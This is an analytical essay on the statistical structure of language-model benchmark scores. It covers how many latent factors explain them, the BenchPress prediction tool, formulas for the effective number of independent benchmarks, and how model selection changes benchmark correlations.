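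They chose rank 2 because it predicted hidden scores best, but the method might have done well by copying scores between near-identical models, such as two successive versions of GPT-5. They therefore removed the newest 17 models and used the older models and two thirds of each new model's scores to predict the rest. On logits, rank 2 still gave the smallest error. On raw scores, the error was almost the same for ranks 1, 2 and 3, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

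After determining the rank, they built a prediction tool called BenchPress. In its main test, they hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them. The median error was 4.6 points, compared with 10.0 when predicting the benchmark's average for every model. The table below compares BenchPress with simpler methods. All of the methods work on logits, and errors are given as a percentage of the true score.

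| Method | Numbers describing each model | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the benchmark | 0 | 15.6% |
| Average standing of the model | 1 | 11.8% |
| One fitted factor with no negative values | 1 | 10.1% |
| Soft-Impute at rank 2 | 2 | 8.5% |
| BenchPress | 3 | 7.8% |

Fitting one number per model gives about 70% of the best method's improvement over the crudest. Fitting more numbers adds a smaller but useful gain. This split is rough because the methods differ in more than how many numbers they fit. A model's average standing does worse than the fitted number, perhaps because it ignores which benchmarks the model was tested on. A strong model tested only on hard benchmarks against other strong models looks average.

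An error of 4.6 points is about as large as the shift in scores that changing the test software can cause, so some of it may be impossible to remove. But some of it may reflect abilities that the components miss. Zeng and Papailiopoulos had GPT-5.5 make the same predictions from the scores of five similar models. Its median error was 4.7 points when the names of the models and benchmarks were hidden, and 3.5 when they were shown. The improvement may have come from real information about the models' strengths or from memorized published scores.

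Some predictions also miss by much more than the median error of 4.6 points, and the typical error varies about fortyfold from one model to another. Predictions are more accurate for reasoning models and high-scoring models, and less accurate for models that resemble no other model in the table. The tool therefore works least well for someone watching for an unusual new model.

BenchPress also works on other data. On a table of 83 models and 207 columns from HELM, its median error was 2.9 points, compared with 4.1 for predicting each benchmark's median. On a table of 653 models and 498 columns from Every Eval Ever, a community collection of evaluation results, the errors were 2.9 and 7.0. On an August 2026 update of the main table, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, BenchPress had a median error of 4.4. These results show that the scores in each collection share a lot of structure, but BenchPress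 kept its rank at 2 throughout, so they don't establish that two is the right number of components for each.

### How firm is the number two?

Zeng and Papailiopoulos's second argument for two dimensions is much weaker than it seems. They point out that two components explain more than 90% of the variance in every block with no missing scores.

The components of a table are ordered by how much variance they account for. The second is the largest of those left after the first, so it must account for at least the average share of the remaining variance. In a small table, few components divide that remainder, so the second's share of it cannot be very small. The last column below gives the lowest two-component share possible in each block, given the size of the first component.

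| Models | Benchmarks | Most components possible | First component | First two | Lowest possible for first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 4 | 4 | 90.4% | 97.6% | 93.6% |
| 11 | 7 | 7 | 78.2% | 91.2% | 81.8% |
| 7 | 10 | 6 | 86.5% | 95.0% | 89.2% |
| 6 | 13 | 5 | 89.6% | 95.9% | 92.2% |

In the block with six models, two components had to explain at least 92.2% of the variance, even if the rest was spread over as many abilities as the table could hold. They were also certain to explain more than 90% in the block with 42 models, because it has only four benchmarks, and almost certain to in the block with seven models. Only in the block with 11 models and seven benchmarks could they easily have explained less than 90%, and there they explained 91.2%.

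The blocks are better evidence for the general factor than for the number of smaller ones. In a table of six models and 13 unrelated benchmarks, the first component would typically explain around 40% of the variance, far below the observed 89.6%. In every block, the second component also explains more than an equal share of the remaining variance, which suggests some further structure. But a few models and a handful of popular benchmarks aren't enough to show whether that structure has one dimension or five.

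The prediction test uses far more data, but gaps in the table also limit it. The average benchmark has scores from about 20 of the 84 models. If the gaps were random, two such benchmarks would share fewer than five models. In practice, popular benchmarks share more models and obscure ones share fewer, so a third factor that affected only obscure benchmarks would be nearly impossible to detect. Smola examined an earlier version of the table, with 83 models, 49 benchmarks and 34% of the cells filled, and concluded that the benchmarks had too few models in common to estimate their correlations well. The later table has many more benchmarks and is sparser.

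The best rank also depends on the method. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried two other factorization methods at ranks 1, 2, 3 and 5. The best rank was 1 for the method that forbids negative values, however the scores were transformed, and 3 or 5 for the method that shrinks the fitted values towards zero. Both methods predicted worse than BenchPress, so their results are weaker evidence about rank. But BenchPress itself was not compared at other ranks, because its designers adopted rank 2 from the Soft-Impute test. BenchPress also subtracts each model's average before fitting its two components, which removes much of the general factor.

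Zeng and Papailiopoulos also found no clear relationship between how closely a benchmark follows the two components and how well BenchPress does on it. The same was true for models. This fits poorly with a simple two-dimensional picture, in which BenchPress should do best on the benchmarks that follow the components most closely. Their measure of fit may partly explain the result, since they computed it after replacing every missing score with the benchmark's average.

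I would therefore not read much into the exact number of factors. There is strong evidence for one large factor and good evidence that something beyond it helps prediction, but it is unclear whether that is one more factor or several. Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe rank 2 as a property of their May 2026 data and suggest watching for a third factor as the table grows.

### What the smaller factors are

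Epoch AI's second component gives its largest positive weights to four tests of multi-step tasks: The Agent Company (simulated office work), OSUniverse and OSWorld (operating a desktop computer), and the game Factorio. It gives negative weights to two vision tests, VideoMME and VPCT, and to the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Epoch AI calls the component "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.

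The five models at the other end are all from OpenAI: GPT-5, o4-mini, GPT-4o mini and two versions of GPT-4o. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so this one could equally have been named after the OpenAI models. It contrasts two developers' models as much as it describes one developer's.

This component has modest statistical support. It was borderline in the parallel analysis, where all later components looked like noise, and even that result may overstate its support. Epoch AI filled gaps in the data with averages from similar cases, which can create shared patterns, so a fair comparison would need random tables with the same gaps, filled in the same way. Successive Claude models are also closely related, so five of them provide less evidence than five unrelated models would. However, the component matches Anthropic's known emphasis on programming and on tasks that a model carries out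 step by step, and Epoch AI did not use that information to compute it.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe their second component as a split between domains. It separates long-document and programming tests (including MRCR v1, RepoQA and BigCodeBench) from competition mathematics (such as AIME 2026) and tests of searching the web for hard-to-find facts (such as BrowseComp-ZH). The component does not rank models by strength, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores higher on it than the much newer GPT-5.5.

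Some benchmarks fit neither component well. A safety test from the OLMES suite has one of the five lowest weights on the general component, and its correlation with its closest match, HumanEval, is only 0.62. HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions, has a negative correlation of −0.79 with its closest match. Such correlations can be based on as few as five shared models, but components that summarize 133 benchmarks well overall can still miss much of what is measured by the one a reader cares about.

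The eight skills that Maimon and colleagues identify look quite different, partly because rotation has spread any general factor among them. They are general language understanding, judging whether one sentence follows from another, reading long documents, truthful instruction following, specialist knowledge, social and ethical judgment, precision, and graduate-level reasoning. Nine tasks have loadings of 0.78 or more on general language understanding, but graduate-level reasoning has only one strong task, the science test GPQA, with a loading of 0.68, and no other above 0.42. The precision factor also depends mainly on one summarization test. When a factor has a single strong task, it is hard to tell whether it reflects a broader skill or the peculiarities of that task.

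The list of skills also depends on the decision to extract eight factors. With six or seven, Maimon and colleagues found that some skills merged or disappeared, and the factors turned by 43 to 60 degrees. With nine or ten, the original eight turned by at most 26 degrees and the extra factors added little. They reasonably take this as support for eight.

### Whether they recur

The most striking match is between Epoch AI's analysis and that of Zeng and Papailiopoulos. Four of the top five models on Zeng and Papailiopoulos's second component are Claude models, and three of those are also in Epoch AI's top five. In both analyses, hard mathematics is at the opposite end from Claude. This is some evidence of a real pattern, especially since the two teams used different methods to fill gaps in the data and their most heavily weighted benchmarks do not overlap.

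However, this is not a clean replication, because both teams analyzed many of the same models, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos took some of their scores from Epoch AI. The results also differ on what Claude models are good at. In Epoch AI's data, tasks that require many steps are on Claude's side. In the larger table, web search and CyberGym, a test of finding software vulnerabilities, are on the opposite side, although both require many steps.

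The age of the benchmarks may explain part of the split in the larger table. AIME 2026 and a February 2026 mathematics contest are at one end, and older programming tests are at the other. The five models at the top of the component all came out between October 2024 and August 2025. A model from 2024 often has no measured score on a test from 2026, so the completed table uses an estimate. Age can't be the whole explanation, because four small models from 2024 and 2025 are at the same end as the newest tests.

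Zeng and Papailiopoulos also see a match with the smaller components that Ruan and colleagues found, because programming is prominent in both. But the second component of Ruan and colleagues puts mathematics and programming together, whereas the newer table puts them on opposite sides. There is also reason to doubt the third component of Ruan and colleagues, which they call programming ability. Only one of their eight benchmarks, HumanEval, tests programming, and their sample includes models built specially for writing code, such as StarCoder and CodeLlama. Such a sample will almost inevitably produce a programming component, which would probably vanish without those models and HumanEval.

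The choice of tasks has a similar effect on the eight skills. None of the leading tasks is a programming test, and no programming skill appears. Grading may also partly explain the gap between general language understanding and reading long documents. Maimon and colleagues scored classification tasks with standard metrics but had a language model, DeepSeek-R1, grade written answers. Most of the leading tasks for general language understanding are classification tasks, while most of those for reading long documents require written answers.

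New kinds of benchmark can also reveal differences that the usual ones miss. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* adapted three psychological tests for ten models. The average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks, which fits a general factor. But the correlation was only 0.09 for the study's visual puzzles, in which the model completes a pattern of shapes. These puzzles correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract patterns, though only six models had both scores. With ten models, a correlation of 0.09 has a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this is only a hint of a separate visual factor. It is consistent with the negative weights of the vision tests in Epoch AI's second component. Neither of the studies that found a single factor in the Artificial Analysis data included a benchmark with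 images.

A direct test of recurrence would remove all models from one developer, repeat the analysis and check whether the same component appeared again. Maimon and colleagues removed a random 30% of the models, which is an easier test to pass because close relatives of the removed models stay in the table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos came closer to the direct test by hiding a developer's other models before predicting the scores of one. The errors did not rise significantly at their threshold of p < 0.01, but the p-value for percentage errors was 0.011. Developer-specific patterns may therefore exist but have little effect on a typical prediction.

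They also hid all benchmarks of the same category as the one they were predicting, such as all other mathematics tests. This made no measurable difference, with p-values above 0.7. The result is only weak evidence against a sizeable mathematics factor, because BenchPress has just two components beyond the model's average and so had little room to use a separate factor for each subject.

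## Turning correlations into an effective number of indicators

The number of factors in a set of scores does not determine how many separate indicators a dashboard effectively contains. Several formulas calculate this effective number from the correlations or the eigenvalues. Each finds how many uncorrelated benchmarks would match the correlated ones in a particular property, but the property differs between formulas. For one set of forty benchmarks, the results range from 1.4 to 40.

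Suppose that every pair of the forty benchmarks correlates at 0.7, slightly below the median of 0.73 that Epoch AI reported. The correlation matrix then has one eigenvalue of 1 + 39 × 0.7 = 28.3, which corresponds to equal weights on all forty benchmarks. The other 39 eigenvalues are 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 and correspond to weights that add up to zero, such as one benchmark minus another. The first component therefore explains 71% of the total variance of 40, and each of the others explains 0.75%.

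### The precision of an average

The average of n uncorrelated indicators, each with variance 1, has variance 1/n. If k indicators all correlate at ρ, their average has variance (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For the forty benchmarks, n is 40/28.3, or about 1.4. Adding more benchmarks barely raises it, because n approaches 1/ρ, which is about 1.43 here, as k grows. If the correlations differ from pair to pair, their mean replaces ρ.

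*A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, 2026) compared 51 models on 12 tests of skills that a robot needs, such as pointing to an object in a picture. The mean rank correlation between pairs of tests was 0.487, which makes the 12 tests equivalent to 1.9 uncorrelated ones.

This formula treats everything that the benchmarks share as unwanted, which is right for a shared error, such as a change in test software that raises all the scores together. But if the forty benchmarks correlate because they all reflect one ability, that ability accounts for 70% of the variance of a single benchmark and 99% of the variance of their average, so the count of 1.4 badly understates the value of having forty benchmarks. To use the formula for errors, an analyst needs the correlation between the errors, which may be much lower than the correlation between the scores.

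### Dominant components

Other formulas measure how evenly the variance is spread over the components. They give k when all k components have equal shares and 1 when one component has all the variance.

The simplest is the stable rank, the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one. For the forty benchmarks it is 40/28.3, or 1.4, the same as the precision count. The two match here because all the correlations are equal, which makes the largest eigenvalue exactly 1 + (k − 1)ρ. Since the stable rank is 1 divided by the first component's share of variance, it gives the same information as that share on a different scale. Mathematicians define the stable rank on the table of scores. Applying the same definition to the correlation matrix means squaring the eigenvalues first, which gives 1.004.

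The participation ratio uses all the eigenvalues:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₖ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₖ²)

If two units of variance are drawn at random from the table, the chance that both belong to the same component is the sum of the components' squared shares of the variance, which is 0.503 for the forty benchmarks. The participation ratio is 1 divided by that chance, or 2.0.

The participation ratio can also be computed without eigenvalues, because the sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squared entries in the correlation matrix. This gives k/(1 + (k − 1)m), where m is the mean squared correlation between different benchmarks. If every pair of benchmarks has correlation ρ = 0.7, then m is ρ², or 0.49, and the formula is the precision formula with 0.49 in place of 0.7. As k grows, the ratio approaches 1/ρ², or 2.04. Sha and Zhao report a mean correlation of 0.95 between the 14 subjects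 of MMLU-Pro, for which the formula gives 1.1, the same participation ratio they found.

A third measure is e raised to the entropy of the shares, −Σ p ln p, where p is a component's share of the variance. Sha and Zhao credit this "effective rank" to Olivier Roy and Martin Vetterli (2007). For the forty benchmarks, it is 5.3, well above the participation ratio. The 39 small components hold only 29% of the variance but contribute 85% of the entropy.

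### Counts that correct for multiple tests

Geneticists needed an effective number to control false positives across correlated tests. A study may test a million genetic variants for a link with a disease, and the tests are correlated because people often inherit neighbouring variants together. If k independent tests each have a false-positive rate α, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ, which is 87% for forty tests at α = 5%.

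The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests, which lowers the rate per test to 0.125% in this example. This is stricter than necessary when the tests are strongly correlated, so geneticists divide by an effective number of tests instead. *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* (Cinar and Viechtbauer, 2022) reviews four ways to calculate it.

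The Nyholt count, based on an earlier formula by Cheverud, uses the variance of the eigenvalues:

1 + (k − 1)(1 − Var(λ)/k)

*Multiple-testing correction in metabolome-wide association studies* explains the reasoning behind the formula. If the variables are uncorrelated, every eigenvalue is 1 and the variance of the eigenvalues is zero. If they are perfectly correlated, one eigenvalue is k and the rest are zero, which gives the largest possible variance. The formula interpolates linearly between these extremes. The variance must be calculated with a divisor of k − 1, as in *Adjusting effective multiplicity (Meff) for family-wise error rate in functional near-infrared spectroscopy*, because a divisor of k would count forty identical tests as almost two instead of one. For the forty benchmarks, the variance is 19.6 and the effective number is 20.9.

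Li and Ji's method counts each eigenvalue of 1 or more as one test and adds the fractional parts of all the eigenvalues. The eigenvalue of 28.3 contributes 1.3 and the thirty-nine eigenvalues of 0.3 contribute 11.7, for a total of 13.0. The method counts a large eigenvalue only once because 28 identical tests would produce an eigenvalue of 28 and should count as one test. Because the eigenvalues of a valid correlation matrix add up to k, the total is always a whole number and changes in jumps. Raising the correlation from 0.70 to 0.72 lowers the total from 13 to 12.

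Galwey's count is (Σ√λ)²/Σλ, which comes to 17.8. The square roots give the small eigenvalues more influence. Gao and colleagues count the components needed to explain 99.5% of the variance. That takes all forty, because leaving out even one loses 0.75%. Smola's rule works the same way with a 90% threshold and would give 27.

Geneticists designed these counts to control false alarms across many correlated tests, so we can check how well they work for that purpose. Suppose the forty scores fluctuate only by chance, with normal distributions correlated at 0.7, and an alarm goes off when a score rises above a threshold. If each alarm has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one going off is 30%. The table shows what happens when the analyst tries to bring that chance down to 5% by dividing the 5% rate per alarm by each count.

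| Count used | Value | Rate allowed per benchmark | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 2.0 | 2.5% | 19% |
| Li–Ji | 13.0 | 0.38% | 4.6% |
| Galwey | 17.8 | 0.28% | 3.6% |
| Nyholt | 20.9 | 0.24% | 3.1% |
| Bonferroni | 40 | 0.125% | 1.8% |

Dividing by about 12 would give 5%, so Li and Ji's count comes closest. In the genetic literature, *Estimating Genome-Wide Significance for Whole-Genome Sequencing Studies* also found good agreement between Li and Ji's count and simulations, and *Challenges and recommendations for conducting epidemiological studies* describes Nyholt's correction as still conservative when the correlation is moderate.

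The participation ratio fails badly at this task, although *Genomic prediction using a cost-effective mid-density SNP platform in spring wheat* calls it equivalent to the genetic counts. The participation ratio and Nyholt's count both depend only on the number of benchmarks k and the mean squared correlation m, but the participation ratio is k/(1 + (k − 1)m), while Nyholt's count is k − (k − 1)m. With forty benchmarks and m = 0.49, the participation ratio is 2.0 and Nyholt's count is 20.9.

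### Why the answers differ so much

Four of these measures belong to a single family. If p is a component's share of the variance, they are all versions of

(Σ pᵠ)^(1/(1 − q))

The exponent q controls how much small components count. Setting q to 0 counts every component with any variance, which gives 40. Setting it to ½ gives Galwey's 17.8. The formula approaches the entropy count of 5.3 as q approaches 1, equals the participation ratio of 2.0 at q = 2, and approaches the stable rank of 1.4 as q grows without limit. Changing q can therefore move the result anywhere from 1.4 to 40 for the same forty benchmarks.

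The choice matters more as a dashboard grows. The next table keeps every correlation at 0.7 and changes only the number of benchmarks.

| Measure | 10 benchmarks | 40 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of an average, stable rank | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Participation ratio | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Entropy | 3.2 | 5.3 | 7.2 | 14.6 |
| Li–Ji | 4 | 13 | 31 | 301 |
| Galwey | 5.8 | 17.8 | 39.2 | 329 |
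| Nyholt | 5.6 | 20.9 | 51.5 | 510 |

The top two rows level off because new benchmarks do little to reduce the dominant component's share of the variance. The genetic counts keep rising roughly in proportion to k because each new benchmark adds some variance of its own and another chance of a false alarm. A dashboard with a thousand such lines would still have a participation ratio of 2, but it would need much stricter thresholds than one with forty.

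Published results allow a similar comparison for real suites. The participation ratios in the last three rows below are calculated from the reported shares or eigenvalues. For the physical tasks, the reported values give only an upper limit on the ratio.

| Suite | Benchmarks | First component | Stable rank | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard, version 2 | 6 | 76% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
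| Artificial Analysis, as analyzed by Zhu | 12 | 79% | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Physical tasks | 12 | 55% | 1.8 | at most 3.1 |
| Tasks for AI agents | 54 | 67% | 1.5 | 2.1 |

The suite with 54 benchmarks has a participation ratio only slightly above that of the suite with six. The formula predicts this for benchmarks with similar correlations, so the small difference does not show that the other 48 are useless.

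### The participation ratio across 22 benchmarks

Sha and Zhao's main measure is the participation ratio, which they call "effective dimensionality". They prefer it to the entropy measure because it gives less weight to small components and so is less likely to overstate a suite's breadth. They subtract each column's mean but do not describe standardizing the columns, so benchmarks with widely spread scores probably have more influence on the result.

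The paper's main example is the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, with six scores for each of 4,576 models. The participation ratio is 1.66, which the paper rounds to 1.7. This is consistent with the first component explaining 75.6% of the variance, which with six scores restricts the participation ratio to between 1.58 and 1.71. Two of the benchmarks, BBH (a set of difficult reasoning tasks) and MMLU-Pro, have a rank correlation of 0.96. At the low end, the correlation is only 0.32 between IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, and MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories.

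They then divide 1.7 by 6 and conclude that only 28% of the scores carry independent information, which doesn't follow. The same division gives 5% for the forty benchmarks correlated at 0.7, but the best linear prediction of one of those benchmarks explains only 69% of its variance when it uses the other 39, and 58% when it uses any two. A participation ratio of 2 therefore doesn't mean that two benchmarks could replace all forty. Similarly, in Navasardyan and Davtyan's physical-task data, only about 47% of a typical benchmark's variance can be predicted from the other eleven.

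Sha and Zhao also computed the participation ratio within individual benchmarks, mostly from right and wrong answers to single questions. To judge whether a value is low, they compare it with the value expected from random data. For T tasks and N models, this is

TN / (T + N)

In a random table, the squared singular values (which are proportional to the eigenvalues) add up to about TN times the variance of an entry. The squares of these values add up to about TN(T + N) times the square of that variance. Putting both sums into the participation ratio gives TN/(T + N). A dashboard of forty unrelated benchmarks measured on only twenty models would therefore have a participation ratio of about 13, because chance correlations in a small sample make unrelated benchmarks look partly redundant.

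| Benchmark | Tasks × models | Participation ratio | Random data | Observed / random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench, instruct version | 1,140 × 126 | 33.0 | 113.5 | 0.29 |
| BigCodeBench, complete version | 1,140 × 153 | 28.9 | 134.9 | 0.21 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 × 134 | 7.9 | 105.7 | 0.08 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,257 × 47 | 6.8 | 46.8 | 0.15 |
| LiveBench | 494 × 195 | 5.9 | 139.8 | 0.04 |
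| MuSR | 3 × 188 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 0.81 |
| BFCL | 1,000 × 109 | 1.5 | 98.3 | 0.02 |
| GAIA | 3 × 3,098 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 0.40 |

Across the full list, the participation ratio ranges from 33.0 for the instruct version of BigCodeBench, in which models write code from plain-language instructions, to 1.2 for GAIA, a test for AI assistants, and EvalPlus, a programming test. GAIA has only three columns, one for each difficulty level, so its ratio could not exceed 3, and we learn little about the two tests by comparing it with BigCodeBench, which has 1,140. But the wide spread does not depend on tables with so few columns, because BFCL has 1,000 columns and a ratio of only 1.5. When Sha and Zhao cut six benchmarks to 300 tasks and 50 models each, the benchmarks ranked in the same order by participation ratio. BigCodeBench fell to 19.7, SWE-bench Verified fell to 7.5, and BFCL stayed at 1.5.

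Many of the 22 entries also overlap. Four are versions of BigCodeBench, five are versions of SWE-bench, and two are the Open LLM Leaderboard at different levels of detail. Merging the versions of each leaves 14 entries, several of which are parts of the Open LLM Leaderboard.

Three references in the preprint have placeholder identifiers ending in zeros, which gives some reason to question its figures. Some of the figures can be checked, because the participation ratio cannot exceed 1/p₁², where p₁ is the first component's share. All 22 entries pass this test. It also helps resolve the conflict between two figures for the first component's share on SWE-bench Verified. A share of 50.5% would limit the participation ratio to 3.9, so the reported 7.9 fits only the other figure, 34.4%.

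Sha and Zhao say that the choice of how to centre the data changes the participation ratio by up to a factor of four, but in their own table the ratio for BigCodeBench falls from 28.9 to 4.4, a factor of more than six. They also report a value of 4.2 for 50 randomly chosen BigCodeBench tasks, but a sample of 100 tasks gave about 18, which implies roughly 16 for 50 tasks. I would use the main list of 22 values but repeat the smaller experiments before relying on them.

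### From 29 dimensions to two

In the complete version of BigCodeBench, models finish partly written code. Sha and Zhao reduced its 29 dimensions to eight that exceed chance and two or three that they call reproducible. The first component was twelve times as large as its limit from the shuffled data, but the eighth exceeded its limit by only 3%. A separate parallel analysis in the appendix gives nine dimensions above chance.

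The estimate of two or three dimensions is slightly high. Across random halves of the models, the first component had an average correlation of 0.86, the second 0.69, and every later one less than 0.5. The third dimension comes from the ranking test, which does not show whether a component recurs in other models.

The participation ratio was also tested on artificial data for 500 tasks and 100 models, with the number of abilities set at values from one to 20. It ranked the data sets by number of abilities in nearly the right order, but overestimated that number by a factor of 1.5 to 8, with the largest errors when there were few abilities. Parallel analysis was more accurate.

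This is why they describe the participation ratio as an upper bound on the number of dimensions, but in general it is not one. For BFCL, the participation ratio is 1.5, but their parallel analysis supports three components. A dominant first component lowers the ratio even if several smaller abilities are real, while noise in single questions raises it. On a dashboard of whole-benchmark scores, where averaging has removed much of the noise and the general factor is large, underestimating the number of dimensions seems to be the greater risk.

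### Counting benchmarks below a cut-off

Another approach is to select benchmarks that don't resemble one another. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied it to 54 benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. They tested eight models, each with two harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), which gave them 16 rows of scores.

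Shi and colleagues started with the benchmark that had the lowest average absolute correlation with the others. At each step they added the benchmark whose highest correlation with any already chosen was lowest. The first 12 benchmarks all had correlations with one another below the cut-off of 0.7. The thirteenth, SWE-bench Verified, reached the cut-off with at least one benchmark already chosen, as did every remaining benchmark. They conclude that about 12 well-chosen benchmarks capture most of the independent information in the suite.

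The same table has a participation ratio of about 2.1. Its first component explains 67.1% of the variance, its second 10.1%, and each of the others less than 6%. The cut-off count and the participation ratio can both be correct, because the count depends on whether each correlation is above or below the cut-off, while the ratio depends on how the total variance is divided among the components.

If every pair of the forty benchmarks correlates at 0.69, a cut-off of 0.7 keeps all of them and the count is 40. If every pair correlates at 0.71, the cut-off keeps only the first one chosen and the count is 1. The participation ratio hardly changes between the two cases, falling from 2.04 to 1.94.

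The two measures also treat unusual benchmarks differently. Suppose that a suite of 54 consists of 42 exact copies of one test and 12 tests unrelated to it or to one another. The cut-off method and Li and Ji's formula both count 13 distinct tests. Nyholt's count is 22, which is too high. The participation ratio is only 1.6, because the 42 copies account for most of the variance. For someone who wants to know whether a dashboard covers unusual skills, 13 is the useful answer, and 1.6 would wrongly suggest that the suite measures little beyond the copied test.

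The count of 12 is uncertain. With 16 rows, two unrelated benchmarks can easily have a correlation of 0.4 or −0.4 by chance, and the rows are not fully independent because each model appears twice. More important, a benchmark can look distinctive because its scores are noisy. CodePDE, a test of writing programs that solve equations from physics, was chosen first and has only five tasks. SLDBench, also among the twelve, has eight. Starting with the least correlated benchmark makes the method likely to pick noisy tests early, and every later choice depends on those picks.

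Shi and colleagues also tried to predict hidden scores from the rest of the table. Three of the 12 supposedly independent benchmarks (BFCL, StrongReject and Reasoning Gym) were among the eight that they could predict most accurately. This may be less contradictory than it looks, because if all models get similar scores on a benchmark, predictions will be close even if nothing else in the table is related to it. This probably happens on StrongReject, where the average is 92%. Still, we can't tell from either list alone which benchmarks provide independent information.

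### Which formula fits which question

The first component's share is enough to judge whether one index can replace a whole dashboard, and the stable rank gives the same information. The participation ratio is better for comparing how concentrated two suites are, as long as their tables have similar shapes and contain the same models. The stable rank and participation ratio will both be close to 1 or 2 for almost any dashboard with a strong general factor, however many benchmarks it includes.

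The precision formula applies when someone plans to average benchmark scores and is concerned about an error that affects many of them. It requires the correlation between the errors, which repeated runs and changes of test software can help to estimate. Using the correlation between the scores themselves would usually make averaging look less useful than it is.

Li and Ji's count is the best of these choices for limiting a dashboard's false alarms, at least when the correlations are roughly equal. The relevant correlations are between chance movements of the lines, and these may differ from the correlations between models' scores. Simulating the alarms directly is safer when the data allow it, because it does not reduce the correlations to a single number.

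The entropy and Galwey counts give small components more influence, which makes them attractive for finding narrow skills. But noise also produces small components, so the counts mean little until the analyst has removed what chance could explain. None of the eigenvalue formulas can identify which benchmarks to drop, because they give only a number. A cut-off or a prediction test can identify them, provided that each benchmark has enough tasks to give a stable score.

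A dashboard meant to detect a jump in one narrow skill needs a different calculation. Subtracting each model's average across the forty benchmarks removes the dominant component and leaves thirty-nine equal eigenvalues, which raises the participation ratio from 2 to 39. Sha and Zhao found a similar change in BigCodeBench, where also subtracting each model's average raised the value from 28.9 to 62.3. In the forty-benchmark example, the remaining variation is 29% of the total. How much of it could reveal a real change in a skill depends on the benchmarks' reliability, because measurement error would produce the same thirty-nine eigenvalues.

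## How the count changes with the models and the period examined

Every estimate of the effective number of indicators is based on correlations between benchmarks, and those correlations depend on which models are included. The same benchmarks can look redundant across all models released since 2019 but largely independent among this year's best models.

### How pooling creates correlation

Suppose that two benchmarks are unrelated among small models and also unrelated among large ones. In each group, the scores on both benchmarks have a standard deviation of 5 points, but the large models average 30 points more than the small ones on both. If the table contains equal numbers of small and large models, each group's mean lies 15 points from the overall mean. This adds 15² = 225 to the variance of each benchmark. It also adds 225 to their covariance, which is the average product of a model's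 two distances from the mean. Within the groups, the variance is only 25 and the covariance is zero, so the pooled correlation is

225 / (225 + 25) = 0.9

The participation ratio of the same two benchmarks falls from 2 to 2/(1 + 0.9²), or about 1.1, when the correlation between their scores rises from 0 to 0.9. Either benchmark alone is enough to distinguish a small model from a large one, but choosing among large models still requires both.

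The correlation also depends on the mix of model sizes. If only one model in ten is large, it is 0.76 instead of 0.9. A leaderboard can therefore look more or less redundant just because people submitted more models of one size.

Removing part of the range has the opposite effect, called restriction of range, and can even reverse a correlation. On the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Sha and Zhao found a rank correlation of about +0.5 between MATH (competition mathematics) and MuSR across 4,576 models, but −0.64 across 188 models with public scores on individual subtasks. Six of the fifteen pairs of benchmarks had clearly negative correlations in the smaller set, while all fifteen were positive in the full one.

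Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to model size, but their own checks suggest otherwise. Holding size constant hardly changes the correlation among the 188 models. Among the 111 of them with 14 to 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, usually used to measure its size), the correlation is −0.68. Across the full leaderboard, holding size constant lowers the correlation to 0.32 but leaves it positive.

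How the 188 models were selected may matter more. Sha and Zhao acknowledge that the sample over-represents well-known models, and a model can become well known by being unusually good at one thing. If two scores correlate at 0.5 and someone keeps only the 4% of models with the highest sum of the two, the correlation among those models is about −0.4. Their sums are similar, so a model that does better on one benchmark tends to do worse on the other. Sha and Zhao did not select models by this rule, so the calculation shows only that selection can cause a reversal of roughly this size.

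Some correlations vary much less. The correlation between BBH and MMLU-Pro is 0.96 in both sets, and it stays between 0.88 and 0.97 in seven other subsets, such as models from a single developer or above a certain size. The case for treating those two benchmarks as near-duplicates is therefore strong.

### Keeping only the stronger half

Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, computed the participation ratio for all models in three collections, then for the half with the highest average scores. The last column of the table, which is not Wang's, gives the ratio that restriction of range alone would produce.

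| Collection | Benchmarks | Models | Ratio, all models | Ratio, top half | Top half, from selection alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard, version 2 | 6 | 458 | 1.88 | 2.86 | 3.5 |
| Versions 1 and 2 combined | 12 | 295 | 2.11 | 4.80 | 4.5 |
| LiveBench | 7 | 37 | 2.63 | 4.74 | 5.2 |

The calculation assumes that scores follow a normal distribution and that every pair of benchmarks in a collection is equally correlated. Keeping the top half of a normal distribution leaves 36% of its variance. Selecting models by their average score reduces only the variance of the general component. With the twelve benchmarks, that component falls from 8.2 units of variance to 3.0, while the other eleven still total 3.8. The participation ratio therefore rises from 2.1 to 4.5.

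The observed rise is smaller than this in two collections and only slightly larger in the third, so Wang's figures provide little evidence that strong models are more specialized than weak ones. They do show that a ratio computed from all models understates how differently the benchmarks rank the strong models, which are the ones a warning system mostly monitors.

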